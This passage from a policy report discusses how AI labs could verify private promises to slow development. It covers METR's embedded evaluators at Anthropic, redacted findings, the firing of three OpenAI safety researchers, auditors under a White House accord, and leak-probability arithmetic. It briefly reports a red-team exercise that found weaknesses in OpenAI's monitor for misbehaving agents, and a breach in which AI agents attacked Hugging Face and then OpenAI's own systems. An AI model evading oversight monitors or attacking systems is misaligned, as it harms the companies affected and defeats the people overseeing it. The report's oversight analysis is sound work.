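Anthropic has made some progress toward this. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive findings.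 Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach.

OpenAI has shown less progress on the same commitment, though Altman had called embedded evaluators a "great idea", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to catch its own misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise was useful, and METR had done much the same at Anthropic in March, but it gave the evaluators only temporary access, and a rival could not use it to learn how fast OpenAI was moving.

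In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants them. METR also isn't independent in the way the law requires of an accountant. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees.

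METR does publish conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, since a lab can dismiss its evaluators but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. This matters somewhat less for a promise between labs, because if Lab A dismissed its evaluators, Lab B could treat that as a broken promise and speed up again. A more serious worry is that a lab could keep its evaluators and deceive them. METR staff acknowledged in 2025 that their review practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

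### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what an assessor can learn and how much of it outsiders can check. METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A lab would need a similar measurement if its rival had promised to limit automated research.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa reports that the evaluators neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased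 models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wrote that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it, and the team was not unanimous. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which shows that a lab's impression of its own speed can be very unreliable.

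Given these margins, even METR's unusually good access would not have settled whether a lab had kept a private promise to work no faster than 1.5 times its old rate. A promise to delay a named training run until January would be far easier to judge, because the lab either starts the run before then or doesn't.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

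On 27 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later the company refused to hand over the full report. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

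The redactions are less of a defect for a deal between labs than for the public. Anthropic wanted to keep the evidence from other developers, and a rival could be given only the verdict, without the evidence. The rival would then have to trust METR, and it has some reason to. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document, as Brinsa recounts, gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR saw both versions and reported the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

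A lab can also influence the verdict by choosing what the assessor looks at. When METR investigated the breach at Hugging Face in August, OpenAI had the right to redact, but METR noted any cut that mattered to its conclusions. METR had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files to read. But its investigation did not cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's response, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A favorable verdict would be weak evidence that a lab had kept its promise if the lab could stop the assessor from examining the relevant computers.

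The assessor also has to be quick. If the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report are monthly payoffs and the slowdown lasts six months, an honest lab gets 3 a month, or 18 in all. A cheat gets 4 a month until its rival finds out, and 2 a month once both are racing again. A cheat found out after three months also ends up with 18, so a lab gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for longer. METR published about twelve weeks after it arrived, barely in time. A six-week slowdown would have ended before METR finished. Evaluators already working inside the lab should be faster.

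### The three dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor depends on employees who will talk to it. On 9 October 2026, less than a month after Altman endorsed embedded evaluators, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

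The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Both versions could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. OpenAI also has a fair interest in controlling its secrets, because no lab would admit an assessor if the lab's employees could hand over anything they liked. But the dismissals are a warning to any rival that planned to rely on METR's verdict, because if employees think that talking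 to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will hear mainly what managers want it to hear. METR's work with OpenAI continued, and the results of its three-week exercise came out thirteen days later.

A deal between labs would therefore need a rule about who may tell the assessor what, written before anyone has something awkward to report. The simplest rule would let any employee speak to the assessor about the promise and make the assessor responsible for keeping everything else confidential.

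### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord will put outsiders inside more companies. When the companies signed it, the administration was considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Each company is to hire an auditor by the end of December, set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a plan for technical controls. These controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board reviews in January and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes.

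Anthropic could not learn from any of this whether OpenAI had put off a training run. The auditors assess safety, and a lab can build a well-controlled model at full speed. Each company also hires its own auditor, who has no duty to inform a rival. Still, the hardest part of setting up an assessor may be getting a lab to admit one. Once an auditor has an office and access to the records, two labs could ask it to check whether a training run had been put off as well. The accord also covers Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which Anthropic's arrangement with METR does not.

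### From two parties to five or more

A lab would have several rivals to watch, while Kennedy and Khrushchev each had only one. Even in that simpler case, Castro, who had promised nothing, blocked inspections in Cuba.

Extra parties raise the trust each lab needs before it will slow, as the assurance game from the start of this report shows. With two labs, both get 4 if both slow and 2 if both race. If only one slows, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above 50%. Now suppose there are five labs and that one lab that keeps racing spoils the slowdown for everyone. Each lab then needs more than a 50% chance that all four of the others will slow. If it thinks each of them is 80% likely to slow, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all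 four slow is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it races. An 80% chance would be enough with one rival, but with four, each would have to be about 84% likely to slow.

More parties also make it harder to punish a lab that cheats. With two labs, the victim knows who broke the deal and can retaliate by speeding up. With five, speeding up also hurts three labs that kept their word, and each victim may prefer to let another complain. False accusations also become more likely. If a check has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, checks on two labs will produce at least one false report about 10% of the time, and checks on five about 23%.

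One response is to start with two or three labs that trust each other and let the rest join later. Another is to ask for less. All six signatories could accept the accord partly because it does not require any of them to slow down.

Chinese developers are a different problem because they would be outside the deal from the start. The earlier estimates put them about seven or eight months behind the American leaders. If they kept up their pace, a seven-month gap would close in about fourteen months with American labs working at half speed, or in seven if the Americans stopped. The gap would close more slowly if Chinese labs depend on copying American advances, since they would have less to copy.

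Competition from outside still allows a short slowdown, but it gives every deal an end date, which weakens the labs' promises. If two labs in a prisoner's dilemma know that their slowdown will last exactly twelve months, neither has a reason to keep its word in the twelfth month, because the other could not punish it afterward. If both expect cheating in the twelfth month, neither loses anything by cheating in the eleventh, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. People usually cooperate for longer than this logic predicts, but labs would do better to tie the end of the slowdown to a result, such as passing a safety test, than to a fixed date.

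A lab that wanted to cheat could also use China as its excuse. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about a pause, wondered whether China would stop if the United States did. An American lab that sped up again could raise the same worry with a rival, which would find it hard to tell whether the fear was real.

Amodei proposes seeking more modest agreements with China first. ABC News reports that he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be even harder. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.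 But nobody has found a way to put an assessor like METR into a Chinese lab, and an American lab's private promise would mean little in Beijing without such an assessor. A treaty would also need equipment that a government could not tamper with, which may be years away.

### How many people can keep the secret

Nine Americans knew about the promise on Turkey. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of nine will do so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. With two hundred people it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. By this arithmetic, the nine had only about a 10% chance of keeping quiet for the 26 years until Sorensen's admission, so they were either more discreet than the assumption allows or lucky. (Some of them also died, which helped.)

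Two hundred people could plausibly notice a slowdown at a lab. Anthropic moved or was moving well over a hundred technical staff to safety work in the autumn of 2026. In the earlier example of a secret concession, the deal stopped being worthwhile once the chance of a leak reached 50%. With two hundred people in on the secret, that would take about four months, compared with more than seven years for nine people. A six-week delay known to two hundred people would have about a 21% chance of leaking.

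However, people can know about a delay without knowing about the promise behind it. John McNaughton ran the removal of the Jupiters without being told why, and a lab can likewise tell its engineers only that a training run is delayed for safety reasons. Knowledge of the promise might be limited to a few executives, their lawyers and the assessor.

The leak rates are invented, and real leaks are not independent. A single grievance can lead many employees to leak at once, while in a contented company perhaps nobody does. For a given chance that each employee leaks, this clustering makes it less likely that anyone does, but makes the risk much harder to predict.

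Leaks can also help to enforce a promise. An employee who approves of a secret slowdown and would never reveal it might be furious enough to talk if the lab secretly broke its promise. For example, the yearly chance that any one person talks might be 1% if the lab keeps its promise and 3% if it cheats.

| People who know | Chance of a leak if the lab keeps its word | If it cheats | Increase, in percentage points |
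|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 24% | 15 |
| 25 | 22% | 53% | 31 |
| 200 | 87% | Nearly 100% | 13 |

In the earlier example of enforcement by exposure, cheating stopped being worthwhile if it raised the chance of exposure by more than about 21 percentage points. Of the three groups in the table, only the group of twenty-five meets that threshold. Nine people are too few to deter cheating, and with two hundred the secret will probably come out whether or not the lab cheats. The exact numbers don't matter much, but a lab that wants its private promise believed might reasonably tell a few more people about it than it would like.

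Staff who change employers take some of this information with them. The leading labs are close together and recruit from each other, and California law voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A researcher who moves from Lab A to Lab B during a slowdown knows whether Lab A was holding back. If Lab B asked, the answer could expose both the lab and the researcher to a lawsuit over trade secrets. Lab B could safely learn something simpler, such as whether people seem to be leaving Lab A out of boredom or fear.

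Whistleblowers are more likely to go to officials or reporters than to a rival. A 2025 California law protects certain safety staff at frontier labs who report a serious danger to the authorities. If a lab quietly restarted a training run that it had promised a competitor it would delay, it might not have broken any law or created such a danger, and an employee who told the competitor would probably have no protection.
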